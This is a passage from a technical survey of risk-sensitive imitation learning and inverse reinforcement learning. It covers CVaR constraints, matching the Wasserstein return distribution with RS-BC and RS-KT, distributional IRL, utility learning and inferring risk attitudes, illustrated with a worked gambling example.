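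Better estimates may not be enough either. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) studied ordinary reinforcement learning with a known safety cost and a limit of 25 per run. On a navigation task with many hazards, one standard algorithm averaged a cost of 19, within the limit, but its worst tenth of runs averaged 139. They also tried four families of stronger constraints, two of which used tail estimates directly. As the penalties grew, the agents almost stopped making progress on the task, and the worst tenth of runs still averaged more than about 130.

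On walking and running tasks with a speed limit, by contrast, several methods brought tail cost within budget while keeping returns high. One did so just by aiming for a lower average cost. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that success depends on whether the agent can reliably produce runs that are both safe and successful. An imitator has an advantage if its expert is careful, because the recordings show that such runs are possible, but it still needs a policy that can produce them.

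### One tail level and no memory

A policy without memory may be unable to match both the expert's tail and her average. In the desk game, suppose the reward is known and the imitator maximizes its average return while keeping its CVaR at level 1/4 at or above the expert's 50 euros. If it gambles with probability $q$ regardless of its money, its CVaR is $50(1-q)$, so it must always play safe. The expert slightly prefers this to frequency matching, so the tail constraint helps. However, the imitator now turns down gambles that she would take and averages 100 euros against her 112.5. If its choices could depend on its money, the same constraint would lead it to exactly her policy.

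Lazzati and Metelli criticize RAIL and RS-GAIL more generally for searching only among Markovian policies, when the best solution to the problem these methods pose is usually not Markovian. Luo and Delage accept the same restriction because Markovian policies are simpler and have worked well in practice. The restriction is sensible for an agent that only needs to avoid bad outcomes, but less so for one that has to reproduce how a particular person takes risks.

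The choice of tail level can matter even more. Lazzati and Metelli object that a mean and one CVaR capture only a small part of the return distribution. Suppose the designer of the desk-game imitator picks level 1/2 instead of 1/4. The expert's worst half of runs averages 50 euros. A player who always gambles ends with 0, 100, 150 or 250 euros with equal probability, so her worst half also averages 50. Her overall average is 125. She satisfies the constraint and earns more than the expert, so the method would choose her policy even if the imitator could observe the money. But she ends with nothing in a quarter of her runs, which never happens to the expert. Under the expert's square-root utility, her returns are worth about 90.5 euros, less than the 91.9 that plain frequency matching achieves.

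This example also qualifies a remark by Lacotte and colleagues that the expert's own policy solves their constrained problem. The remark holds only if no other policy has a lower average cost and an equally good CVaR at the chosen level. When the reward is unknown, RS-GAIL also has to account for other cost functions, such as one that penalises pressing the risky button. This moves its policy closer to the expert's frequencies and makes the extreme policy less likely. Constraining the CVaR at level 1/4 as well would rule out the extreme policy, but a designer who doesn't already know the expert's risk attitude has no obvious way to tell which levels matter to her.

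## Can an imitator match the expert's whole distribution of returns?

An imitator can match the expert's whole return distribution if it knows the reward and keeps track of what it has earned so far. The designer then no longer has to guess which tail levels matter to the expert, because matching the distribution fixes the CVaR at every level. Lazzati and Metelli call this return distribution matching. They search all history-dependent policies for the one that minimises

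$$\mathcal{W}\big(\eta^{\pi},\eta^{E}\big)=\int\big|F_{\pi}(x)-F_{E}(x)\big|\,dx,$$

where $\eta^\pi$ and $\eta^E$ are the return distributions of imitator and expert, and $F_\pi$ and $F_E$ are their cumulative curves. This is the Wasserstein distance. In the desk game with the 100-euro windfall it is 37.5 euros for every Markovian policy and zero for a policy that does what the expert does.

### What a small distance guarantees

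Suppose each reward lies between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and the number of steps, $H$. Lazzati and Metelli show that if the distance between the expert's and imitator's return distributions is at most $\epsilon$, their means differ by at most $\epsilon$, their variances by at most $4H\epsilon$, and their CVaRs at any level $\alpha$ by at most $\epsilon/\alpha$.

The CVaR bound follows from comparing quantile curves. The area between the two cumulative curves equals the area between the two quantile curves, $F_\pi^{-1}$ and $F_E^{-1}$. CVaR is the area under a quantile curve from 0 to $\alpha$, divided by $\alpha$. The two CVaRs therefore differ by at most the area between the curves divided by $\alpha$.

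This bound puts an upper limit on the CVaR gap, unlike Lacotte and colleagues' theorem, which has the same factor $1/\alpha$. But the factor is large when $\alpha$ is small, so a designer worried about rare disasters needs a very close match.

The expert's and imitator's expected utilities also stay close, differing by at most $L\epsilon$ if the slope of the utility function never exceeds $L$. The square root's slope is unbounded near zero, but $|\sqrt a-\sqrt b|$ never exceeds $\sqrt{|a-b|}$, so for this utility the expected values differ by at most $\sqrt\epsilon$.

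Total variation is a stricter measure that compares the probability of each exact return, so it treats 1.000 and 1.001 as no more alike than 1 and 100. This is why Lazzati and Metelli's lower bound for total variation grows exponentially with the number of steps. In their proof, the reward gives each combination of step, state and action its own decimal place, so every history has a different return, and an imitator can match the distribution of returns only by matching the distribution of whole trajectories. But with two states and two actions, none of those returns is larger than about 0.0001. Measured by the Wasserstein distance, every policy is therefore nearly perfect in that environment, which seems a more sensible assessment.

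### Why the running total is enough

Adding the running total $y$ to the state supplies what ordinary occupancy matching misses. The return is the running total before the last step plus the last reward, so the frequencies at the last step determine the whole return distribution:

$$\eta(g)=\sum_{s,a} d_H\big(s,\;g-r_H(s,a),\;a\big).$$

Here $d_H(s,y,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ with total $y$ at the last step and taking action $a$. An imitator that matches the occupancy measure on the augmented state therefore matches every feature of the return distribution. One policy that does so is

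$$\pi_h(a\mid s,y)=\frac{P^{E}(s_h=s,\;y_h=y,\;a_h=a)}{P^{E}(s_h=s,\;y_h=y)},$$

the ratio that BC learns, with the total added. It averages the expert's behaviour over all histories that lead to the same state and total. The proof works forward through the steps, showing at each one that expert and imitator reach every combination of state and total equally often. It holds for any expert, whatever in her past she responds to.

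If rewards have many decimal places, almost every history may have its own total, and the augmented state is then as hard to work with as the full history. Lazzati and Metelli solve this by rounding each reward to the nearest multiple of a grid size $\theta$. Each reward moves by at most $\theta/2$, so a return moves by at most $H\theta/2$. Rounding changes both the expert's and the imitator's returns, so it adds a total error of at most $H\theta$.

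With ten steps and a grid of 0.01, for example, the error is at most 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The running total before the last step has at most 901 values, while ten states and five actions give about $2\times10^{15}$ possible nine-step histories.

### RS-BC: counting actions by state and running total

Lazzati and Metelli's first algorithm, risk-sensitive behavioural cloning (RS-BC), needs only the recordings and the reward:

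1. Round the rewards and compute the running total at every step of every recorded trajectory.
2. For each step, state and total, count how often the expert took each action.
3. Give each action a probability equal to its share of the count. If the expert never reached a combination, choose at random there.

The algorithm does not need the full reward function if the recordings show the reward at each step. Its guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the distance is at most $\epsilon$ after

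$$N=\tilde{O}\left(\frac{SH^6\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^3}\Big(A+\ln\frac1\delta\Big)\right)$$

trajectories, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. The important feature is that no term grows exponentially with the number of steps. Halving the error takes about eight times as many trajectories, and doubling the number of steps takes about 64 times as many, or eight times if the tolerated error doubles too.

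However, the bound is extremely pessimistic. For a problem with two states, two actions and five steps, using the constants from the proof, it requires about 300 billion trajectories to guarantee a distance of at most 0.5 with 95 per cent confidence. In simulations of problems that size, RS-BC had an average distance of 0.081 after 20 trajectories. Lazzati and Metelli suspect that the bound depends more strongly on $H$ than necessary.

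### RS-KT: matching a histogram of returns

The second algorithm, RS-KT (for "known transition"), also needs the transition probabilities. It ignores which actions the expert took and looks only at what she earned:

1. Add up the rounded rewards of each recorded trajectory and make a histogram of the returns.
2. Among all policies on the augmented state, find the one whose return distribution is closest to the histogram.

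The second step is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve reliably. The unknowns are the probabilities $d_h(s,y,a)$. One set of constraints starts every run in the starting state with a total of zero. Another makes the probability of arriving at each state and total equal the probability of acting from there, and a third computes the return distribution from the last step. The objective, the area between two cumulative curves, is also linear if each absolute difference gets its own variable. Dividing each $d_h(s,y,a)$ by its sum over actions then gives the policy.

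RS-KT needs at most

$$N=\frac{2H^2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

trajectories, however many states and actions there are. For five steps, a distance of 0.5 and 95 per cent confidence, that is about 740. The number of states drops out because the recordings only have to reveal the distribution of a single number, the return. A classical result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, limits how far the cumulative curve of a sample can stray from the true one, and it takes no account of how complicated the process behind the numbers was. The known environment supplies everything else.

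Lazzati and Metelli point out that standard imitation learning needs a number of trajectories that grows with the number of states, even when the transitions are known. This comparison favors RS-KT, because RS-KT is given the reward, while the standard guarantees must hold for every possible reward. An imitator given both the reward and the transitions could also match the expert's *mean* return using a number of trajectories that doesn't depend on the number of states, since it would only have to estimate one average.

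Ignoring the expert's actions also has a drawback. If two routes give the same returns and the expert always takes the left one, RS-KT may take the right one. This is harmless if the known reward captures everything she cares about. But if she avoids the right-hand route because of a school that the reward leaves out, RS-KT won't learn to avoid it.

### Simulations with random experts

Lazzati and Metelli tested both algorithms on the 50 random MDPs where BC's error had levelled off, and on further sets of 50. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance to the expert's return distribution after 10,000 trajectories. The grid size is 0.05 unless stated otherwise.

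| States, actions, steps | Expert | RS-BC | RS-KT | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 5 | history-dependent | 0.005 | 0.011 | 0.068 |
| 2, 2, 5 (grid 0.5) | history-dependent | 0.022 | 0.106 | 0.068 |
| 2, 2, 20 | history-dependent | 0.012 | 0.041 | 0.151 |
| 50, 5, 5 | history-dependent | 0.005 | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| 2, 2, 5 | Markovian | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

RS-BC imitates every history-dependent expert more closely than BC does. BC does best with the Markovian expert, because the running total then only splits the data into smaller groups. The harm from this splitting is clearer with 20 trajectories, where BC's distance was 0.085 and RS-BC's was 0.102.

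Rounding reduces RS-KT's accuracy more than RS-BC's, because even a coarse total gives RS-BC information that BC lacks. With the coarse grid, RS-KT does worse than BC, and with 50 states it does no better than BC. When Lazzati and Metelli chose a grid that fitted the rewards exactly, RS-KT's distance fell to 0.004 in the smallest environments and 0.011 in those with 20 steps.

Another experiment used 300 states, where RS-KT's theoretical advantage should be greatest. RS-KT's linear program would have been slow to solve, so the experiment measured only how close the histogram of returns was to the expert's true return distribution. After 10,000 trajectories, the histogram's distance was 0.008, and RS-KT's own distance can be at most about twice that. RS-BC's distance was still 0.166, hardly better than its 0.169 after 20 trajectories.

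This last result is puzzling. With 50 states, RS-BC reached 0.032 after 300 trajectories. Its bound grows in proportion to the number of states, which suggests that about 1,800 trajectories should do as well with 300 states. Something besides the number of states may therefore have limited RS-BC's performance.

None of these experts had a risk attitude. To create a history-dependent expert, Lazzati and Metelli turned each history into a list of numbers and multiplied it by random weights to get the probabilities of the actions. The expert's actions therefore depended on the past, but not on a preference for one return distribution over another. The simulations test whether an imitator can handle history dependence, not whether it can copy human caution.

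The random experts may also make BC look better than a risk-sensitive person would. BC's distance of 0.068 is only 1.4 per cent of the range of possible returns, compared with 15 per cent for the 37.5 euros in the desk game. A random expert's reactions to different histories partly cancel out when BC averages them, whereas the desk expert's choices depend on exactly the quantity that determines her return.

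### When the reward is unknown

RS-BC and RS-KT require a known reward function. If the designer can narrow the reward down to $d$ candidates, or knows that it is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, the imitator can keep a separate running total for each candidate or feature. The number of combinations of totals then grows exponentially with $d$. With 101 possible totals for each of three candidates, there are about a million combinations for every state and step.

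If nothing is known about the reward, Lazzati and Metelli ask for the policy with the smallest distance under the *least favourable* reward:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r}\;\mathcal{W}\big(\eta^{\pi}_r,\eta^{E}_r\big).$$

This is much more demanding than the worst case over expected returns that led to occupancy matching. In the desk game, consider a reward that pays 1 for a lucky coin toss and 1 for gambling. The expert gambles only after a lucky toss, so she gets 0 or 2 with equal probability. The memoryless imitator gets 0 with probability 1/4, 1 with probability 1/2, and 2 with probability 1/4. The means are equal, but the distance between the two distributions is 0.5 because the imitator sometimes gambles after an unlucky toss and sometimes doesn't gamble after a lucky one.

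Lazzati and Metelli prove that on the order of $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ trajectories, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to estimate the expert's return distribution under every reward. If the transitions are known, the policy that best fits those estimates has a return distribution within $2\epsilon$ of the expert's for every reward. The amount of data needed is therefore manageable, but finding the policy requires searching all history-dependent policies against all rewards, and they assume a solver that can do this. There is no practical algorithm yet. Restricting the search to policies that use a state augmented with a single running total of reward may exclude every good solution, because each reward has a different running total.

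### Distributional inverse reinforcement learning

Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to infer an unknown reward that can itself be random, so the same action in the same state can yield a different reward each time. For instance, a robot may or may not break a fragile object with the same grip. Their method, DistIRL, uses only recordings to learn a policy and a probability distribution of rewards for each state-action pair.

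Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the expert's mean return is at least as high as the learner's. This condition compares only means, so it cannot distinguish steady returns from variable ones with the same mean. Wu and colleagues replace it with first-order stochastic dominance. One return distribution dominates another if its cumulative curve is nowhere higher, meaning that a return below any given amount is no more likely. Every agent who prefers more to less then ranks the dominant distribution at least as high, whatever their risk attitude.

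The objective measures how far the expert is from dominating the learner:

$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\max\big(F_E(z)-F_\pi(z),\,0\big)\,dz.$$

This quantity is one part of the Wasserstein distance, the area where the expert's cumulative curve lies above the learner's. Wu and colleagues prefer it for inferring rewards because a distance can be used to make two distributions equal but doesn't express that the expert's should be better. Training adjusts the reward model to shrink this area and the policy to enlarge it, which keeps pushing the learner to outperform the expert.

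Dominance is a strong requirement, though, because a choice that suits the expert's risk attitude need not suit all others. In the desk game with the 100-euro windfall, the area is 18.75 euros when the learner is the memoryless imitator, even under the true reward. The expert prefers her own returns, but someone who only wanted to reach 150 euros would prefer the imitator's, which reach it half the time, while hers reach it a quarter of the time. While the learner still differs from the expert, the objective can therefore favor a reward of zero everywhere over the true reward, because the area is then zero.

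Wu and colleagues use a prior, an initial guess at what rewards look like, to help choose among the candidates. Training minimises the average area plus a penalty for differing from the prior. They claim only to recover a reward distribution compatible with the recordings, the prior and the other assumptions, not the one true reward.

#### Distortion risk measures

The policy's side of the objective is too hard to optimise directly, so Wu and colleagues substitute a distortion risk measure. This is a weighted average of the quantiles of the return,

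$$M(Z)=\int_0^1 F_Z^{-1}(v)\,w(v)\,dv,$$

with non-negative weights $w(v)$ that integrate to one. Equal weights give the mean, and CVaR puts all the weight on the worst fraction $\alpha$. Another example, Wang's measure, shifts weight smoothly towards bad outcomes or good ones depending on a single parameter.

One distribution dominates another exactly when every such measure gives the first at least as high a value. DistIRL uses only one measure, which the designer chooses before training, so its condition is weaker than dominance. Wu and colleagues use CVaR at level 0.05 in the main experiments unless they say otherwise. Each round of training estimates the quantiles of the learner's return, moves the policy towards actions with a higher risk measure, and then updates the reward distributions. The policy depends only on the current state, so it could not reproduce the desk expert's choices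 unless that state included her money.

Wu and colleagues recorded ten runs by a risk-averse agent choosing between two goals in a small gridworld. One goal gave a reliable reward. The other gave a reward with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and the agent avoided it in nine of the runs. DistIRL inferred that both goals were valuable and that one had a variable reward. Bayesian IRL also gives a distribution over rewards, but it fits only average returns and did not recover the variability.

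DistIRL could infer the variance because its designers assumed that the agent was cautious. If the choice is treated as a single step, an agent that maximises CVaR at level 0.05 values a normally distributed reward with mean 1 and variance 1 at about −1.06. It would value a guaranteed reward of −1.06 equally, and a risk-neutral observer would attribute the agent's avoidance of the goal to a poor average reward. If the designers had assumed CVaR at level 0.5 and kept the mean at 1, the same value would imply a variance of about 6.7. The recordings alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

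#### Mice and simulated robots

Wu and colleagues also applied DistIRL to 159 recordings of freely moving mice that received no explicit reward. They treated behaviours such as grooming and sniffing as states and compared the inferred rewards with dopamine measured in the mice's brains. The correlation between inferred mean reward and mean dopamine was about 0.3, which is higher than with a deterministic reward but accounts for only about 9 per cent of the variation. The inferred distributions also resembled the dopamine distributions more closely than those from Bayesian IRL. However, dopamine is an imperfect proxy for reward. Because the method's designers had fixed the risk measure, the result also does not show how cautious the mice were.

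In the simulated robot experiments, a robot that moved too fast or leaned too far had a one-in-ten chance of receiving a large penalty. Experts trained on CVaR provided ten demonstrations per task. On HalfCheetah, a running robot, DistIRL's average return was 3,469, compared with 3,540 for the expert and 2,828 for BC. On Hopper, DistIRL averaged 886, the expert 892 and BC 346. DistIRL's estimated return distribution on HalfCheetah was also closer to the expert's than Bayesian IRL's was in mean, variance and tail shape.

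In these tests DistIRL assumed much the same risk attitude as the one that had produced the demonstrations. Wu and colleagues checked how much this mattered by changing the risk measure on HalfCheetah:

| Assumed risk measure | Attitude | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR at 0.05 | strongly averse | 3,540 |
| CVaR at 0.9 | nearly neutral | 2,851 |
| Wang, 0.9 | strongly averse | 3,439 |
| Wang, 0.05 | nearly neutral | 2,670 |
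| Wang, −0.5 | seeking | 1,755 |
| Wang, −0.9 | strongly seeking | 445 |

(The first figure is higher than the 3,469 in the main results for what appears to be the same setting.) Two quite different measures work well as long as both are clearly risk-averse, so the designer does not need the exact measure. But a designer who assumes the opposite attitude loses most of the return. The designer could not use such a table to choose a measure, because computing these returns requires the true reward. Wu and colleagues leave learning the risk measure from demonstrations to future work.

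### Equal returns from different attitudes

RS-BC and RS-KT don't need to assume a risk attitude, but they don't recover one either, so they have the same difficulty as BC when the game changes. In the desk game with the 100-euro windfall, a player with square-root utility and a more cautious player with logarithmic utility both play safe when they have nothing and gamble when they have 100 euros. With enough data, RS-BC copies both players perfectly and learns the same policy from each.

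Now let the windfall be 30 euros. The square-root player gambles whenever she holds more than 6.25 euros, so she gambles here. The logarithmic player gambles only with more than 50, and so plays safe. RS-BC has no recordings with a total of 30, so it chooses at random for both. RS-KT can recalculate its policy for the new game, but it still tries to match the histogram of returns from the old game, which is the same for both players.

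## Can the risk attitude itself be inferred from behaviour?

To predict what an expert would do in a new game, an imitator needs her risk attitude as well as her past choices. The difficulty is that one choice can have several explanations. Suppose an expert with no other money takes a sure 50 euros over an even chance of 150 or nothing. Let $q$ be the probability of winning that she has in mind, $v$ what the prize is worth to her, and $U$ her utility function, with $U(0)=0$. Her refusal shows only that

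$$q\,U(v)\le U(50).$$

At least three explanations fit:

- She has square-root utility, so the gamble is worth 37.5 euros to her.
- She is risk-neutral, but the prize is a voucher that she values at only 90 euros. The gamble is then worth 45.
- She is risk-neutral and values the prize at the full 150, but she believes that she would win only 30 per cent of the time. The gamble is again worth 45.

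Varying the sums does not necessarily reveal a player's risk attitude. A player with square-root utility and no other money accepts an even chance of a prize only if the prize is at least four times the sure sum. The same is true of a risk-neutral player who thinks her chance of winning is a quarter, and of a risk-neutral player who knows the chance is even but values every prize at half its face value. All three would give the same answer to every such offer.

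Other choices do separate the original three explanations:

| Choice | Square-root utility | Prize worth 90 | Believed chance of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original choice, with 1,000 euros already in hand | gamble | sure 50 | sure 50 |
| The prize for certain, or 100 euros in cash | prize | cash | prize |
| A sure 50, or the prize if the original gamble would have lost | sure 50 | sure 50 | gamble |

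The reversed bet in the last row can reveal the mistaken belief. Someone who thinks the gamble wins 30 per cent of the time must think it loses 70 per cent of the time, so the reversed bet is worth 105 euros to her. An expert who takes the sure 50 in the first and last rows and the prize in the middle row fits none of the three explanations. She could be a cautious player with exponential utility, whose choices do not depend on her wealth. Recordings of everyday behaviour seldom include such a set of choices.

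### How caution ends up in the reward

Ordinary IRL assumes that the expert is risk-neutral and knows the odds, so it can explain her refusal only by the value she places on the prize. Half that value must be at most 50 euros, so she must value the prize at 100 or less. Suppose the method infers a value of 90. An imitator trained on this reward refuses the original gamble, as she did. But when offered a choice between a sure 100 and a 90 per cent chance of the prize, it takes the 100, because it values the gamble at 81. An expert with square-root utility values the same gamble at 121.5 and accepts it.

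The inferred reward is even less useful in the desk game with the 100-euro windfall. The expert refuses the gamble when she has nothing, which implies that the prize is worth at most 100, but she accepts it when she has the windfall, which implies that it is worth at least 100. If the state does not include how much money she has, the only value that fits both choices is exactly 100. That value makes both actions equally good, so the reward cannot be used to predict when she will gamble.

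Economists face a similar problem in dynamic discrete choice, a branch of econometrics that infers preferences from sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that its standard models and much of modern IRL share a formula for the probability of an action:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. In the economists' interpretation, people only seem to choose at random, because they know things that the observer does not. This describes the desk expert well, since the observer cannot see her money. But the formula treats whatever is hidden as a random addition to the value of each action. She gambles in half of all runs, so the formula implies that the two actions have equal values, and the prize again comes out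 at 100.

IRL is misspecified when it assumes the wrong link between an agent's goals and her choices. Lazzati and Metelli, citing work by Skalse and Abate, warn that misspecification can make an inferred reward much less useful for describing, predicting or imitating behaviour. The harm depends on how much the situation where the reward is used differs from the one where it was inferred. Rawat and Rust describe an IRL model of route choice with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips, which improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. If drivers avoid a road because its travel times are erratic, a risk-neutral model may represent this as a dislike of the road itself. Its recommendations could still be good until the road became more reliable.

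### Preferences and beliefs

Economists often want to know people's preferences to predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has taxed new cars heavily for so long that past data are little help in predicting what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study by Gillingham and colleagues that estimated the preferences of Danish car owners and used them to simulate other tax rates. It found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on petrol could raise revenue, cut emissions and make most citizens better off. A behavioural clone of Danish car buyers could not have predicted these effects, because it would have been trained only on their choices under the old tax.

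Such predictions assume that the decision maker's beliefs about the odds are correct, which economists call rational expectations. The basic model that Rawat and Rust set out uses the same transition probabilities for what happens and for what the decision maker expects. If a person misjudges the odds, an analyst using the model will attribute her mistake to her preferences. The risk-neutral player who believes the chance of winning is 30 per cent would appear to value the prize at 100 euros or less.

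The assumption is hard to drop because, in the inequality at the start of this section, the choice depends on the product of the belief $q$ and the value $U(v)$. A lower belief can therefore always have the same effect on the choice as a lower value. To separate them, a researcher needs either a direct measure of beliefs, such as a survey, or a choice like the reversed bet, which changes the effect of the belief without changing the prize.

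### Utility learning with a known reward

Lazzati and Metelli distinguish three problems: inferring the utility function when the reward is known, inferring the reward when the utility function is known, and inferring both. Ordinary IRL is the second problem with a linear utility function. They solve the first, which they call utility learning, and leave the third, which they consider the most interesting, to future work.

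They assume that the expert knows the odds and maximises the expected utility of her total return. Her utility function must be continuous and strictly increasing, and they fix its scale by setting $U(0)=0$ and making the utility of the largest possible return equal to that return. The feasible set contains every utility function that makes her policy optimal:

$$\mathcal U=\big\{U:\;J^{\pi_E}(U)=J^*(U)\big\},$$

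where $J^{\pi_E}(U)$ is the expected utility of her policy and $J^*(U)$ is the highest that any policy can achieve. In the desk game with the 100-euro windfall, her two choices give two conditions:

$$U(150)\le 2\,U(50),\qquad 2\,U(150)\le U(100)+U(250).$$

The square root satisfies both, and so does any increasing curve through these points:

| Return | 0 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
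| Utility | 0 | 75 | 100 | 137.5 | 250 |

This curve is steep at first, then flatter, then steep again. Suppose both players can choose between a sure 100 euros and an even chance of 50 or 150. The square-root player values the gamble at about 93 euros and refuses it. The player with the bent curve accepts it, because its expected utility is 106.25, against 100 for the sure sum. The recordings of the desk game fit both players equally well, so we can't tell from them whether a player would accept this gamble.

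Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities in a feasible set may have no optimal policy in common once the transition probabilities or the rewards change. They also construct a case where, even in the original environment, a policy is almost optimal under one feasible utility but falls short of optimal by at least 1 under another. An imitator that stays in the original environment can avoid this problem by copying the expert's actions directly, as BC does.

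Recordings from more environments shrink the feasible set, because the utility must be consistent with the expert's behaviour in all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the learner can identify her utility uniquely if it knows all her optimal deterministic policies for every possible reward and every set of transition probabilities. The theorem requires at least three states, two actions and two steps.

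A classical way of measuring utility makes this result plausible. An experimenter offers the expert a choice between a sure 50 euros and a chance $q$ of winning 250, and raises $q$ until she switches to the gamble. At that point $U(50)=q\,U(250)$. The square-root player switches when $q$ reaches about 45 per cent and the player with the bent curve at 30 per cent, so their choices differ when $q$ is 40 per cent. Repeating the procedure for every sure sum would trace the whole curve.

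The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of environments, but a rough estimate needs far fewer. If the expert never makes a mistake, seven questions that each halve the remaining range of $q$ determine $U(50)$ to within 1 per cent of the full scale. Real people are less consistent, as the 15-person study suggested.

### CATY-UL and TRACTOR-UL

Lazzati and Metelli offer two algorithms for working with finite data. CATY-UL tests whether a proposed utility is compatible with the recordings:

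1. In each environment, estimate the expert's return distribution from her trajectories and calculate its expected utility.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities from samples, then plan over the augmented state to find the highest expected utility that any policy can achieve.
3. Subtract the first number from the second, add up the differences over all environments, and accept the utility if the total is at most a threshold $\Delta$.

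For example, CATY-UL can test whether the desk expert is risk-neutral. With a linear utility, the best policy always gambles and earns 125 euros on average. She earns an average of 112.5 euros, which is 12.5 less. CATY-UL rejects risk neutrality with a threshold of 10 euros and accepts it with a threshold of 15. The threshold must allow for limited data and expert mistakes, but raising it also makes CATY-UL accept more risk attitudes.

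The theory guarantees the right answer, with high probability, for utilities whose total is more than $\epsilon$ away from the threshold. Testing one utility requires a number of expert trajectories in each environment that grows with $N^2H^2/\epsilon^2$, where $N$ is the number of environments and $H$ the number of steps. Testing many utilities with the same data requires a number that grows with $N^4H^4L^2/\epsilon^4$, where $L$ is the steepest slope allowed for the utilities. Halving $\epsilon$ therefore takes four times as many trajectories for one utility and 16 times as many for many utilities.

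TRACTOR-UL searches for a single compatible utility. It starts with a guess and, in each round, finds the best policy for the current utility in every environment. It then simulates that policy, compares its return distribution with the expert's, and updates the utility:

$$U\;\leftarrow\;\Pi\Big(U-\beta\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\eta_i^{U}-\eta_i^{E}\big)\Big).$$

Here $\eta_i^U$ and $\eta_i^E$ are the return distributions of the simulated policy and the expert in environment $i$, $\beta$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result to the nearest increasing curve that is not too steep. The update raises the utility of returns that the expert gets more often than the simulated policy does and lowers the utility of those she gets less often. The output is the average of the utilities from all rounds.

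Suppose the search in the desk game starts from a straight-line utility. The best policy under this utility always gambles and ends with 0, 100, 150 or 250 euros, each a quarter of the time. The expert ends with 50 euros half the time, 100 a quarter of the time and 250 a quarter of the time. With a step size of 50, the update raises $U(50)$ from 50 to 75 and lowers $U(150)$ from 150 to 137.5. The expert's policy is now optimal, so the two return distributions agree and the utility stops changing.

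The result is the bent curve in the table above. TRACTOR-UL has worked correctly, but the curve implies that the expert would accept a fair bet that she would in fact refuse. Observing her in only one environment is not enough to prevent this error.

When Lazzati and Metelli ran TRACTOR-UL on their participants' answers, it converged fastest with large steps. They attribute this partly to the many utilities that fit behaviour in a single environment. In simulations with several environments, the best step size could be much smaller and the search took more rounds. Adding states or actions made each round slower but did not increase the number of rounds. These experiments measured how quickly the search converges, so they give little indication of how well the learned utility would predict a person's choices in a new game.

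### Behavioural models of choice

Ratliff and Mazumdar, in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, use a model based on prospect theory. Their agent judges each outcome by how much better or worse it is than expected. If $y$ is this difference, its subjective value is

$$v(y)=\begin{cases}k_+\,y^{\zeta_+}, & y>0,\\ -k_-\,(-y)^{\zeta_-}, & y\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The weights $k_+$ and $k_-$ set how much gains and losses matter, and the exponents $\zeta_+$ and $\zeta_-$ set the curvature on each side. The value $Q(s,a)$ of an action is the level of expectation at which the subjective gains and losses cancel out on average:

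$$\mathbb E\Big[v\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big)\Big]=0.$$

This model gives a fourth explanation for refusing the gamble. With both exponents equal to 1, an even chance of 150 or nothing is worth $150/(1+k_-/k_+)$. If losses count twice as much as gains, the gamble is worth 50, and anyone more averse to losses refuses it. A windfall she already has would make no difference, because she evaluates surprises rather than her total. If gains and losses have the same weight and exponent, the gamble is worth 75 whatever the exponent, so we could learn nothing about curvature from this choice.

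The learning method assumes a known reward and an agent that usually picks the action with the highest value. It adjusts the parameters step by step to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Each step requires the rate at which the action values change with the parameters, and Ratliff and Mazumdar derive an equation for that rate. They also modify $v$ slightly near zero, where its slope can be infinite.

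They tested the method on simulated agents in a gridworld, measuring the total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities and the learned ones. With 1,000 trajectories and the right type of value function, the average distance over all states was between 0.0003 and 0.047. With 10,000 trajectories from a prospect-theory agent, the average distance was 0.015 for a prospect-theory model and 0.054 for an exponential one, which cannot curve in opposite directions for gains and losses. But even the exponential model reproduced the agent's most likely path, so a good match in the recorded environment is weak evidence that the model of risk is correct.

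In another test, simulated passengers decided whether to take a ride at the current price or wait, with prices and travel times taken from real data for Washington, D.C. The average distance was at most 0.013. The simulated passengers followed the models that the method assumes, so this test cannot show whether real passengers do.

### Asking the right questions

A learner that can choose which situations the expert faces does not have to wait for informative ones. Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, give an agent a series of choices and use each answer to pick the next question. They have robo-advisers in mind, which often use questionnaires to learn a client's preferences.

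Cheng and colleagues describe an agent by a cost function, which measures how bad each outcome is, and a risk measure made up of CVaRs at one or more levels. The learner knows neither, but has a finite list of candidate pairs that includes the right one. They prove that for any two different pairs on the list, there are two gambles between which the corresponding agents would choose differently. Well-chosen questions can therefore separate the cost function from the risk attitude, which recordings of a single situation often cannot do. The learner doesn't need to infer the agent's beliefs about the odds, because it sets the odds and assumes that the agent accepts them.

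The theorem requires at least three outcomes with different costs. With only two, every agent prefers the gamble with the smaller chance of the worse outcome, however cautious she is. In the expert's case, the sure 50 euros is the third outcome. Without it, she could only choose between different chances of winning 150 euros or nothing, and her choices would reveal nothing about her risk attitude.

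After each answer, the learner calculates every candidate's regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one by that candidate's standards. Each candidate's weight is proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-k\sum_{n}\text{regret}_n\Big),$$

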